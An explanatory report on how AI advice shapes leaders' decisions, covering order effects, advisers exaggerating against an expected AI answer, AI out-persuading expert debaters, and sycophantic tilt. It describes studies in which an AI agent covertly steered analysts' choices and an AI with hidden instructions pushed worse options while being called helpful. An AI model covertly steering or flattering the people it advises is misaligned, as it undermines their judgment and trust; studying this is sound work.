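In all the trial experiments, nobody answered the side that came last, so it is hard to tell how much of its advantage came from being fresh in people's minds and how much from the lack of a reply. Courts evidently value the last word, though they disagree about who should get it. Qiao and Lagnado note that UK rules let the defence make final representations before a verdict, while in the United States the government typically gets a final rebuttal.

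A missing reply can matter more than the order in which advice is heard. In the belief-adjustment example, the AI's good news raises the prime minister's belief from 0.5 to 0.7. If the energy adviser then mentions the pipeline, the belief falls to 0.42. If the adviser has gone home, it stays at 0.7, which is 0.28 higher. Reversing the order of the same two items changes the final belief by only 0.16. Even a prime minister with a perfect memory and no bias about order would make this mistake, because they never heard about the pipeline.

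An experiment with AI assistants suggests that wrong advice persuades people more often when nobody corrects it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an AI for up to five minutes, and then answered again. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 percent of the time, against 67 percent for one that had always been right. Without this feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time. An energy adviser's objection would probably help less than the feedback did, because it is less conclusive, but a leader making a one-off decision about a gas reserve won't learn the correct answer until February.

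Without feedback, people also need some other way to decide whom to trust. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) found that they tend to rely on advisers who share their own biases. This is a reason to worry about sycophancy regardless of when the adviser speaks.

Privacy is harder to assess, because these experiments did not compare taking advice alone with taking it in front of colleagues. Its main effect may be that nobody else can reply to the advice. Adelman found order effects in two-person teams as well as in individuals, which suggests that having somebody else in the room is not enough to prevent them. Both officers in a team, however, had seen the same information in the same order, whereas the energy adviser knows about the pipeline.

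A leader can also ask an AI the same question several times, which few would do with a general. If each answer independently has a 30 percent chance of favouring the option the leader prefers, the chance of at least one such answer in three attempts is 66 percent. A leader who stops asking after getting that answer has chosen which advice to hear last by its conclusion. Repetition can also make one argument feel like several. If the prime minister treats the mild-winter forecast as new each time the AI mentions it, a single forecast raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.7, then 0.82, then 0.89.

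Using an AI may also make people more willing to trust it. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people who received AI advice became more confident in the AI, whether they had asked for the advice or the researchers had assigned it. This increases the influence of later consultations, even those held before the human advisers speak.

Some leaders will try to bring their advisers back into the private conversation by giving the AI the advisers' papers. This helps, since the AI can then respond to the advisers' reasons, but the order of the papers can also affect its advice. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave two OpenAI models the same criminal cases that Wojciechowski and colleagues had used. The order of the evidence affected the guilt ratings of GPT-4o and, less strongly, those of GPT-5.2,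 and changing the instructions did not reliably remove the effect. Newer models may do better, but if they don't, the AI's advice could depend on which department's paper the leader pastes in first or last.

### When to expect a late consultation to count for more

Advice from the AI is most likely to count for more because it comes last when it contradicts the human advisers with a strong argument, several days after they spoke, and the leader acts straight away. Working through the argument in a long conversation probably adds to the effect. In the trial experiments, the advantage of coming last ranged from about 3 percentage points in work by McKenzie and colleagues to 19 among people in Qiao and Lagnado's work who judged the evidence piece by piece. An advantage of either size could tip a close decision but would be unlikely to overturn a firm one.

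A leader who consults the AI right after a meeting but decides a week later should not give its advice extra weight for coming last, and might even favour the people who spoke first. Nor should coming last add weight if the AI agrees with everybody else, or if the leader knows why its answer is out of date. In these cases the AI can still influence the leader because it is persuasive or because nobody corrects it, but it would have about as much influence if the leader had consulted it earlier under the same conditions.

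## How human advisers change their advice when an AI will speak after them

So far the energy adviser has recommended 100 days of gas whether or not the prime minister asks an AI later that evening. But if the adviser has learned that the prime minister tends to ask an AI before signing, and expects it to answer 80, the adviser has a reason to recommend something other than 100 in the meeting. The AI can then change the decision even on evenings when the prime minister doesn't ask it, because the adviser has already changed the recommendation.

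The adviser can fairly easily predict roughly what the AI will say by asking it the same question, but is less able to predict whether the prime minister will ask it too.

### Advising against an answer nobody has given yet

Liu and Sinchaisri build a model on this combination in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*. A decision maker wants to estimate an unknown number and starts with a prior estimate. An adviser recommends a figure. With probability p, the decision maker also consults an AI. The decision is an average of the available figures, each weighted by how precise the decision maker believes it to be. If the prior has a weight of 1, the adviser a weight of a, and the AI a weight of m, then:

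- without the AI, decision = (prior + a × advice) ÷ (1 + a)
- with the AI, decision = (prior + a × advice + m × AI answer) ÷ (1 + a + m)

Relative trust, t, is the AI's weight divided by the combined weight of everything else, so t = m ÷ (1 + a). The general practitioners mentioned earlier, who gave AI risk assessments an average weight of 0.54, would have a t slightly above 1.

The adviser has a target, which may simply be an honest estimate of the right answer, and wants the decision to land as close to it as possible. In the basic model, the adviser knows what the AI will answer but must speak before knowing whether anyone will consult it. The recommendation that minimises the expected squared distance from the target is:

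advice = target + (target − prior) ÷ a + c × (target − AI answer)

The middle term corrects for the decision maker's prior and would be there without any AI. The last term is the counteraction, a push in the opposite direction from the AI's answer. Its strength is:

c = (1 + 1/a) × pt ÷ [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p]

Even the best recommendation usually leaves some expected loss:

loss = p(1 − p)t² ÷ [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p] × (target − AI answer)²

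In the gas example, suppose the prime minister's prior and the adviser's target are both 100 days, the AI will answer 80, and a and t both equal 1. The formulas then give these results, in days except for the last column:

| Chance of consulting the AI | Adviser says | Decision without the AI | Decision with the AI | Average squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 101 | 101 | 90 | 10 |
| 50% | 108 | 104 | 92 | 40 |
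| 67% | 113 | 107 | 93 | 44 |
| 90% | 128 | 114 | 97 | 28 |
| 100% | 140 | – | 100 | 0 |

If the prime minister is certain to ask the AI, the adviser says 140 and the decision comes out at 100. But an adviser who says 140, confident that the prime minister will ask, gets an order for 120 days if the prime minister doesn't. At even odds the adviser says 108, and the decision is too low if the prime minister asks the AI and too high otherwise. The loss is zero when consultation is certain or impossible, and peaks when the probability of consultation is p = 1 − 1/(t + 2), which is two-thirds here.

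The adviser doesn't need a selfish motive to do any of this. Someone who believes that 100 is right, and that the prime minister will give the AI's 80 too much weight, will exaggerate to protect the decision. But if the right answer is 80, saying 108 instead of 100 makes the decision worse, moving it from 90 to 92 with the AI and from 100 to 104 without it.

Exaggeration also helps only modestly. At even odds, an adviser who plainly says 100 leaves an average squared miss of 50, and the optimal exaggeration reduces that to 40. Many advisers would probably not risk their credibility for that improvement. Liu and Sinchaisri extend the model to include a penalty for departing from a benchmark, such as a figure the ministry has already published, and the adviser then chooses a figure between the benchmark and the full exaggeration.

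More trust in the AI makes advisers exaggerate more, but only up to a point. At even odds, the counteraction is strongest when t is about 1.4, then fades because an adviser whom the leader hardly listens to gains little by exaggerating. Even then, the loss keeps growing as trust rises. It also grows if the leader believes the AI knows personal details the adviser doesn't, which is plausible for a prime minister who has spent months telling the AI about coalition troubles.

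The model has no order effect, since the average is the same whichever figure the leader hears first. The AI comes last only in that the adviser has to commit before it answers. If the leader gave the AI's answer extra weight because it came last, the effect would resemble a higher t.

A bigger simplification is that the decision maker takes the 108 at face value. A prime minister who has worked with the adviser for years may learn to discount the adviser's estimates, and might then discount an honest 100 as well. The adviser in the model can also give only a number, while a real one could say, "The AI will probably tell you 80, because it doesn't know that the pipeline has closed." That honest explanation would likely do more good than inflating the estimate by eight days.

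### Sixty-nine city managers

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an online experiment with 69 people, who took part as a university course assignment. Participants played city managers and forecast figures such as the number of applications to a grant programme. They made a first forecast, saw advice and then made a final forecast. The researchers scripted all the advice, including the figures they attributed to AI.

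In the most relevant rounds, participants saw one figure from an "enterprise AI", which stood in for the adviser, and another from a "personal AI". Sometimes the researchers counteracted the personal AI's figure by setting the enterprise figure equally far from the true answer on the opposite side. If the true answer was 100 and the personal AI gave 80, the enterprise AI gave 120. The average error was 24.9 with counteraction and 30.3 without it. The estimated reduction in error was 5.5, but the 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 15.4 to an increase of 4.5, so counteraction may not have helped.

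Averaging the two AI figures would have produced no error under counteraction, but people also hold on to their first guess. In earlier rounds with both AI sources, participants gave about 35 percent of the weight to their own forecast, 37 percent to the enterprise AI's and 28 percent to the personal AI's.

The experiment tests whether exaggerated advice can improve a decision. It doesn't show whether human advisers exaggerate, because the researchers exaggerated the advice themselves and attributed it to software. The weights suggest that t = 1 may be too high for people like these participants, whose estimated t was 0.39. With t = 0.39 and even odds, the energy adviser would say 105 instead of 108, and the average squared miss would fall from 40 to about 10.

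Another part of the experiment is relevant to the uncertainty about whether people will consult the AI. Participants could see the personal AI's figure only if they typed in a code before time ran out. With the shortest code, they obtained it about half the time. Over two such rounds, however, 28 people never obtained the figure and 29 obtained it both times. If everyone had consulted the AI at the same rate and independently in each round, about 17 people would be expected never to obtain it and about 18 to obtain it both times.

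If leaders are similarly consistent, p is close to 0 or 1 for an adviser who knows the leader well, and the loss is small. The loss would be greatest under a new leader or one who keeps the habit secret.

### Advisers who want to look well informed

The adviser Liu and Sinchaisri describe cares about the decision. Many real advisers also care about their reputation, which can push their advice towards the AI's answer instead of away from it.

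*Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) models experts who publicly answer a yes-or-no question one after another. Each has private evidence that is right with a known probability, and none can prove what their evidence says. They know no more about their own ability than the audience does, and they want only to appear well informed once the truth comes out. Under these assumptions, an expert contradicts the prevailing view only if their evidence is strong enough to overturn it. For example, an expert whose evidence is right 70 percent of the time reports it honestly when the shared estimate of the chance of "yes" is between 30 and 70 percent. Outside that range, the expert repeats whichever answer is already considered more likely.

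Suppose a prime minister wants to know whether the coming winter will be colder than usual, and everyone starts at 50 percent. The AI is right five times in six, and its evidence points to a cold winter. Two advisers, right 70 and 75 percent of the time, both have evidence for a mild one. If the AI goes first, the estimated chance of a cold winter rises to 83 percent. Neither adviser's evidence alone can bring that below 50 percent, so both agree with the AI, and the prime minister prepares for cold. If the advisers go first, they lower the estimate to 30 percent and then to 12.5 percent, and the AI raises it to only 42 percent, so the prime minister reaches the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

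Ottaviani and Sørensen prove more generally that when the best-informed expert speaks first, and doesn't have strong enough evidence to outweigh everyone else combined, the leader loses all the other experts' evidence. To avoid this, the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, had its lesser judges speak first in capital cases. That order is not always best, because two junior experts who agree can silence a third who knows somewhat more than either. With five or more experts of similar ability, there may be no order that recovers all their evidence.

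This is a good argument for letting the AI speak last. If it knows more than any single adviser, consulting it at the start of a meeting could narrow the discussion that follows. But if the advisers can predict its answer, or have already asked it themselves, that answer could narrow the discussion even when the AI speaks last.

Reputation may matter even more when nobody ever learns the right answer. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that experts then start to care how their advice compares with other people's. A prime minister who can't tell afterwards whether 100 days was necessary may judge the energy adviser by how far the advice was from the AI's 80, so 85 is safer to say than 100. An adviser who cares mainly about the gas would say 108. Junior advisers are probably more tempted to say 85 because they have careers to protect, but Ottaviani and Sørensen leave differences between junior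 and senior experts for future research.

### When the last speaker wants something

Some speakers influence a leader by choosing what to investigate. In *Sequential persuasion*, Li and Norman (2021) assume that speakers take turns commissioning studies, and each sees the earlier results. The speakers know each other's preferences, can investigate anything, and cannot falsify or hide what they find. In this model, except in knife-edge cases, adding a speaker at the beginning cannot leave the leader less informed, but adding one at the end can.

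In one of their examples, the leader starts out 80 percent sure of a claim. A speaker acting alone would commission a study that leaves the leader certain 60 percent of the time and at 50 percent otherwise. With a later speaker who has different preferences, a belief of 50 percent would prompt another study, which would move the leader to either zero or 67 percent. The first speaker does better by avoiding this, and so commissions a vaguer study that leaves the leader either certain or at 67 percent, where the later speaker would not commission another. The leader now ends up certain only 40 percent of the time, and so learns less despite having one more source.

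An AI would have this effect only if it behaved as though it preferred some decisions to others. A consistent bias might be enough, even if nobody intended it. An AI that always uncovered the whole truth would remove the problem, but it would have to be able to discover any fact, and the AI in the gas example can't find out about the pipeline.

D'Agostino and Seidmann find that advocates who have the same evidence never prefer to present first and sometimes prefer to present second. When their evidence differs, presenting first can be better. The energy adviser and the AI have different evidence, so the theory does not show in general which of them benefits from the order.

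In Li and Norman's model, extra turns before a speaker's final turn do not affect which beliefs can survive to the end, although whoever opens the debate may gain from one. Speaking again after someone else, however, can matter. A second briefing before the prime minister consults the AI would therefore add little, while a phone call after the AI has answered might change the outcome. The model places no limit on how much a speaker can communicate in one turn, though, whereas a minister may have only five minutes.

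### Choosing advisers when the leader also has an AI

An AI can make a biased adviser less honest even if neither speaks last. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult one or two advisers. Each adviser has a private hint about the right policy, has a known bias, and can lie. If there are two, they report simultaneously.

A slightly biased adviser stays honest because a lie might move the decision too far. For example, an adviser who wants a little more gas than the prime minister does might get far too much by lying. When the leader has another source, each report moves the decision less, so lying is safer. If the right policy lies somewhere between 0 and 1 and advisers are equally informed, the leader can trust a sole adviser whose bias is at most 1/8. Adding a second truthful adviser lowers that limit to 1/10. By the same formula,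 adding an AI that knew as much as four such advisers would instead lower it to 1/16.

For example, an adviser with a bias of 0.11 is honest when advising alone. If the leader adds an honest AI that is equally well informed, the adviser's reports stop being credible. The leader has gained one source and lost another, so the leader's expected squared error stays at 1/24. It would have fallen to 1/30 if both had been honest.

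Migrow and colleagues conclude that a leader should sometimes do without a loyal but less informed adviser to keep a better-informed one honest. The leader should switch to the loyalist only when the expert is too biased to advise honestly. They give the example of former British prime minister Boris Johnson, whose adviser Dominic Cummings, they think, made others less willing to speak frankly. The example is one interpretation of a chaotic period in British politics and doesn't test their model.

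If the AI is the loyal but less informed adviser, the advice is that the leader should sometimes not consult it. This helps only if the expert believes the leader isn't consulting it. A prime minister can publicly dismiss a human loyalist, but nobody can verify that the prime minister has stopped asking an AI questions in private. By this reasoning, experts could become less frank even under a leader who never uses AI.

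### Saying nothing, or working on the AI instead

Advisers who expect an AI to speak after them can withhold evidence, as well as exaggerate, echo or lie. This is mostly conjecture, although there is relevant theory on why advisers withhold evidence. *Competence and Advice* (Denisenko, Hafer and Landa, 2024) models an adviser who prefers to stay closer to the status quo than the leader does, and who can either show the leader genuine evidence or keep quiet. The leader acts more boldly on evidence from a competent adviser, so a competent adviser has more to lose by sharing it. In many circumstances, less competent advisers are therefore more forthcoming.

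The model has one adviser and no AI. When the adviser keeps quiet, the leader follows a default policy. With an AI available, the leader would presumably follow its answer instead, which makes silence more attractive to an adviser who likes that answer. A finance minister who wants to spend less on gas and knows about the pipeline could stay silent and let the AI recommend 80 days, while the energy adviser would have more reason to speak up.

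Advisers might also try to change the AI's answer. In the gas example, when the prime minister consults the AI, raising the adviser's figure by one day raises the decision by a quarter of a day, while raising the AI's answer by one day raises the decision by half a day. The prime minister doesn't consult the AI every evening, so changing its answer has the larger average effect only if the chance of consultation exceeds two-thirds.

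This could be harmless. If the adviser gets the pipeline report into the material the AI reads, and the AI then answers 100, the adviser has nothing left to counteract and the decision is 100 every evening. But a minister with a weaker case could influence the AI in the same way, by writing departmental papers with the AI in mind or publishing convenient forecasts where it is likely to find them.

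One possible remedy for both problems is to require departments to hand over all their evidence. Denisenko and colleagues find that this can backfire when advisers also choose how much to find out, because competent advisers may gather less. A ministry that has to give the AI everything it knows about the pipeline might decide not to ask when the repairs will finish.

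## How far AI advice moves decisions

The energy adviser has a reason to exaggerate, or to retreat to 85 days, only if the AI's answer is likely to change what the prime minister does. The argument's third premise is that advice from AI models changes decisions, including those of experienced people. The evidence is uneven because experiments measure different things, and the largest ones measure opinions. People can change their opinion without acting on it, or follow a recommendation without really thinking about it, and in both cases they may not realise how much the AI influenced them.

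### Champion debaters against AI

By 2025 researchers knew that AI models could shift political opinions in conversation. That year Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science*, that extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive. Changing the prompt's instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. The most effective instruction they tried was to provide information, and conversations with more checkable claims shifted opinions more. The study did not settle whether AI could out-persuade skilled people who were trying hard to win.

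*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments comparing AI with human persuaders. About 4,000 people rated their agreement with British policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed them by text with either an AI or a person, and rated them again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much further each group of persuaders moved opinions than a chat about a non-political topic did.

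| Persuaders | Who they were | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 132 online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, typically with about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 |
| Selected lay people | 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 semifinalists or better from major international competitions | 8.3 |
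| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after two sessions practising with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI | Six models from four companies | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the AI still beat them by 4.6 points. A shift of 13 points on an agreement scale needn't change what anyone would do, but 48 percent of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a person.

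The AI's main advantage seems to have been that it said more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

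The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching led the debaters to make about 50% more claims. They still made fewer than five per conversation, yet they matched an AI that made 12.

Advisers to a prime minister would also face fewer restrictions than these debaters, who couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. An energy ministry can put forty claims in an option paper and send it days ahead. But the prime minister may not read them all, and can't ask the paper a follow-up question at eleven at night.

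The effect on opinions mostly fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 of them rated the proposals again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A prime minister who signs the gas order the same night acts while the effect is strongest. One who returns to the question next summer would hold almost the same opinion as before the conversation. It is not yet known whether repeated conversations with the AI in the meantime would sustain the effect.

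### When people have to pay

In a fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity. The AI, which was instructed to explain what donations achieve, raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group, while the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

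An experiment with a larger prize found no clear effect on donations. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The average was £25.80 among those who discussed the decision with ChatGPT, £28.30 among those who discussed it with another participant, and £30.40 among those who had no advice. None of these differences was significant, but the results are compatible with AI advice having reduced donations by as much as £10. People still rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers.

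The AI's instructions probably explain much of the contrast between the two experiments. In the first, the researchers told the AI to raise donations. In the second, they told it that a user would ask for advice, and it mostly accommodated whoever was asking. When Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested a figure in conversation, the average was only about £37, nearly the same as the human advisers' £36. It affirmed what the person was doing in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for the human advisers.

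A leader's AI is unlikely to have instructions to campaign for 80 days of gas, so ordinary advice probably has smaller effects than those Hackenburg and colleagues found. But an AI that moves its answer towards the prime minister's 100 can also have an effect that wouldn't show up in a comparison of final decisions. The prime minister may become surer of 100 and less willing to listen when the finance minister objects the next morning.

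### Fifty analysts and a coin

In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, published *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, which reports a trial where the AI did take sides. The trial tested what the paper describes as the usual assumption, that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics for working out what caused what. They used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs the analysis, to help them judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme. To reach a recommendation, they had to make four choices, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI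 advice and expert judgment*).

According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a coin flip secretly determined which option the agent would favour for each of the four choices and for the final recommendation. The agent was told to argue honestly, not to alter the data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four analytical choices, the analysts sided with the agent 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. This means an option attracted about 86 percent of analysts when the agent favoured it and about 14 percent when the agent favoured the alternative, a gap of 72 percentage points. The researchers had publicly registered this gap as the first of four outcomes, but only after 17 participants had started.

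| Registered outcome | Effect of the agent's lean (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option on the four analytical decisions | +72 | below 0.001 |
| Recommending that the programme expand or end | +17 | 0.069 |
| Making a recommendation that didn't fit the analyst's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a side the analyst had already taken | +53 | below 0.001 |

The second and third results are not statistically significant. With only 50 people, the trial could have missed a real effect, but it provides no firm evidence that arguing for expansion made analysts recommend it.

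The agent may have influenced the recommendation indirectly, though. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82 percent of the recommendations just from how the agent leaned on the four earlier choices, compared with 61 percent from always guessing the more common recommendation. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 percent, according to IT Home's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), so choosing a different measure or comparison could presumably move the estimate across that threshold.

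In the gas decision, for example, a prime minister may insist on setting the number of days personally but accept without discussion the AI's assumption that the reserve should cover an average winter instead of the coldest in twenty years. That assumption could account for most of the difference between 80 and 100 days.

It is unclear how much of this was persuasion. KIberblick reports that on 77 percent of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, and that on 39 percent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many of the analysts probably had no opinion to change. When analysts had taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analysts switched 60 percent of the time, which is a better guide for a leader who does have opinions. But this figure probably rests on a few dozen cases, because the trial contained only about 200 analytical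 choices and the agent usually gave its view first.

It was also reasonable to follow the agent. Both options were defensible, and IT Home reports that serious flaws appeared in 6 percent of the analyses done with AI, compared with 55 percent of those done without it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. A leader who gets help this good has good reason to keep using it, and would gradually hand over choices that an audit for errors would not flag.

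### Reasons that leave out the AI

When the analysts justified their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, even though they remembered most of their decisions accurately. KIberblick also reports that nobody suspected the agent had an assigned position, and that the people who always followed it were as confident as everyone else.

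The 15 percent may understate how many people knew that the agent had influenced them. Somebody who has to explain why they measured yield per hectare will naturally give a reason without saying who suggested it, just as people often use a colleague's argument without crediting the colleague.

A leader's silence about an AI's influence matters to the people around them, whether or not the leader is aware of that influence. Suppose the prime minister cites the forecast of a mild winter to explain the order for 80 days. The energy adviser will then argue about the forecast, and may never learn that the 80-day figure came from an AI that had not seen the pipeline report.

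People can also fail to notice that advice is working against them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues in which 233 participants considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or personal problems, such as a fight with a close friend. Some consulted an AI with hidden instructions to promote a worse option, which raised their odds of preferring one by roughly five to eight times. Between 76 and 87 percent of this group, depending on the version of the AI and the type of decision, still called it helpful. For a neutral AI, the figure was 87 to 97 percent, so a few people may have sensed that something was wrong with the manipulative one.

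Good advice isn't necessarily more persuasive than bad advice. In Jones and colleagues' test without feedback, an always-wrong assistant persuaded people 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for an always-right one. In a separate experiment with feedback, participants trusted AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent. Trust in the AI tended to start high and fall only when people saw it make mistakes.

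However, the questions were so hard that students in a trial run got only 47 percent right, when guessing would have given 50. The results are therefore most relevant to leaders who ask an AI about subjects they know little about. Advisers who argued for the truth did have an advantage with people who were already confident in their answer, which is somewhat reassuring about leaders who know the subject.

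### Executives and security professionals

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, come closest to testing company leaders. They showed nearly 300 managers and executives the chipmaker Nvidia's recent share prices and asked them to forecast the price a month ahead. Half then consulted ChatGPT, while the others talked with their peers. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their revised forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. Discussion with peers made forecasts more cautious and more accurate.

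The finding about accuracy is weaker than it looks because everyone forecast the same share over a single month. If Nvidia's price had soared, the optimists' forecasts would have been more accurate. The changes in optimism and confidence don't depend on what the price did next, so they are better evidence that a conversation with ChatGPT affects executives. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's authoritative tone and detailed answers made people overconfident. Peers may have helped simply because they disagreed with one another, which a single AI model doesn't do unless someone asks it to. ChatGPT has changed a great deal since the study, and a newer model might give a more cautious forecast.

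AI can instead make people who work in security hesitant. In *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, Whyte (2025) put American national security decision-makers through a simulated crisis involving different kinds of AI. They became warier and less assertive when they saw AI shaping important developments. Whyte found no such reluctance when AI was absent or only gave limited help to human analysts. The university's account, from the VCU Wilder School, reports almost 700 participants, including Europeans, and describes a small group who believed AI could eventually replace their whole profession and who took reckless risks.

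This experiment is weaker evidence about advice than its number of participants might suggest, because it studied how people respond to AI as a force in a crisis, including as a threat. Its most relevant result is that participants showed no extra caution when AI was only a limited aid. A leader who thinks of the AI as a research assistant may not become warier just because the crisis is serious, even if the AI's answer determines the decision.

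The evidence on whether expertise protects people is mixed. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals do a data-science hiring test with an AI agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, but finished less. In Anthropic's trial, neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence.

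Chance could explain the difference, since both samples are small. Expertise may also help people catch mistakes but have little effect when both answers are reasonable. An energy minister would probably notice if the AI had misread the country's gas consumption, but might still accept its choice of whether to plan for an average winter or a cold one.

### A leader with staff, stakes and strong views

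Leaders often hold strong views, which should reduce the AI's effect but not eliminate it. In the lottery experiment, people's planned donations strongly predicted their final choices. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. Still, many people who opposed a policy came to support it within 15 minutes. They had nothing to lose by changing their minds, while a prime minister who has promised parliament 100 days would have to explain the change.

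The effect of high stakes is harder to predict. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, points out that Anthropic's trial used a fairly low-stakes task that didn't engage people's values much, and suggests that people are easier to influence on tasks that matter less to them. This is plausible, but none of these experiments varied the stakes to test it. A leader facing a dangerous decision might check the AI's claims more carefully, or might question it for two hours instead of 14 minutes and hear far more of its arguments.

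Staff probably make the biggest difference. In most of these experiments, the participant had nobody else to ask. The debaters and canvassers were strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI may not have the same advantage over people the listener knows and trusts. An adviser with ten years' service can draw on a reputation and argue face to face, which none of the text experiments tested. Staff can also catch a false claim, as the energy adviser could with the pipeline, but only if they see the AI's answer before the decision.

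The findings should apply best to questions where a leader has no settled view and more than one answer is defensible. Even very opinionated leaders face many such questions, because they tend to have views about goals and fewer about the assumptions and steps involved in reaching them. At Krafton, ChatGPT's warning about the earn-out didn't change the chief executive's goal, but its advice on how to proceed shaped much of what the company did.

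## Which way AI advice leans

In Anthropic's trial with analysts, a coin flip decided which way the agent leaned. Any lean in the advice a prime minister gets from an AI must have another source. The argument's fourth premise is that such a lean exists and tilts many decisions in a consistent direction. It could come from what the leader already thinks, from the interests of whoever the model reports to, or from the model's own priors, meaning the views it defaults to when nobody has told it what they want.

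All of these can produce the same answer, but changing one thing at a time shows which is responsible. If the AI gives 80 days of gas as its answer to a prime minister who favours 80 and 95 to one who favours 100, it is leaning towards the leader's opinion. If it gives 80 when it works for the finance ministry and 100 when it works for the energy ministry, on the same facts, it is leaning towards the ministry it works for. If it gives everyone 80 when the evidence would support 100 just as well, the answer reflects its priors.

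### What the leader would like to hear

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that has more factual information than the person it advises. The AI's objective combines accuracy with the person's perceived welfare, which is roughly how well off the person feels after hearing the answer. Including perceived welfare gives the AI an incentive to tilt its answer towards what the person would like to believe.

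A simplified version with the gas reserve, which is not Egorov and Sonin's own, shows the effect. Suppose the AI chooses the answer that minimises

(answer − truth)² + k × (answer − figure the leader hopes for)²

where k is the weight on pleasing the leader. The best choice is then

answer = (truth + k × figure the leader hopes for) ÷ (1 + k)

Suppose k is 1 and the prime minister hopes for 80 days because the money could go to hospitals. If the country needs 100 days, the AI's answer is 90. If the country needs 120, the answer is 100. Both answers are too low, and they are also less sensitive to the facts, since 20 extra days of need add only 10 days to the answer.

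A prime minister who understands the tilt can undo it by doubling the answer and subtracting 80. But answers also vary for reasons unrelated to gas, such as the wording of the question, and doubling the answer doubles that variation. If wording moves the answer by 5 days, the corrected estimate is off by 10, while an untilted answer would have been off by 5. This is why, in Egorov and Sonin's model, people who know about the tilt still learn less. They can correct for its predictable part but can't restore the sensitivity that the AI has removed. People who underestimate the tilt do worse because they mistake the AI's accommodation for information.

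Egorov and Sonin find that the distortion does most damage when a leader's beliefs and wishes diverge. It is milder in the case people usually worry about, where leaders already believe what they want to believe and the AI confirms it. In *Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?* (2026), an article about their model, Egorov adds that people torn between belief and wish are probably the most likely to consult an AI. A prime minister who suspects that 100 days is right but badly wants it to be 80 is torn in this way. Krafton's chief executive was too, but ChatGPT's first answer was not the one he wanted, so the tilt evidently does not always determine the answer.

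The model also predicts that better-informed people get less tilted advice, which is a reason to read the option paper before asking the AI.

### Sycophantic advice, less extreme choices

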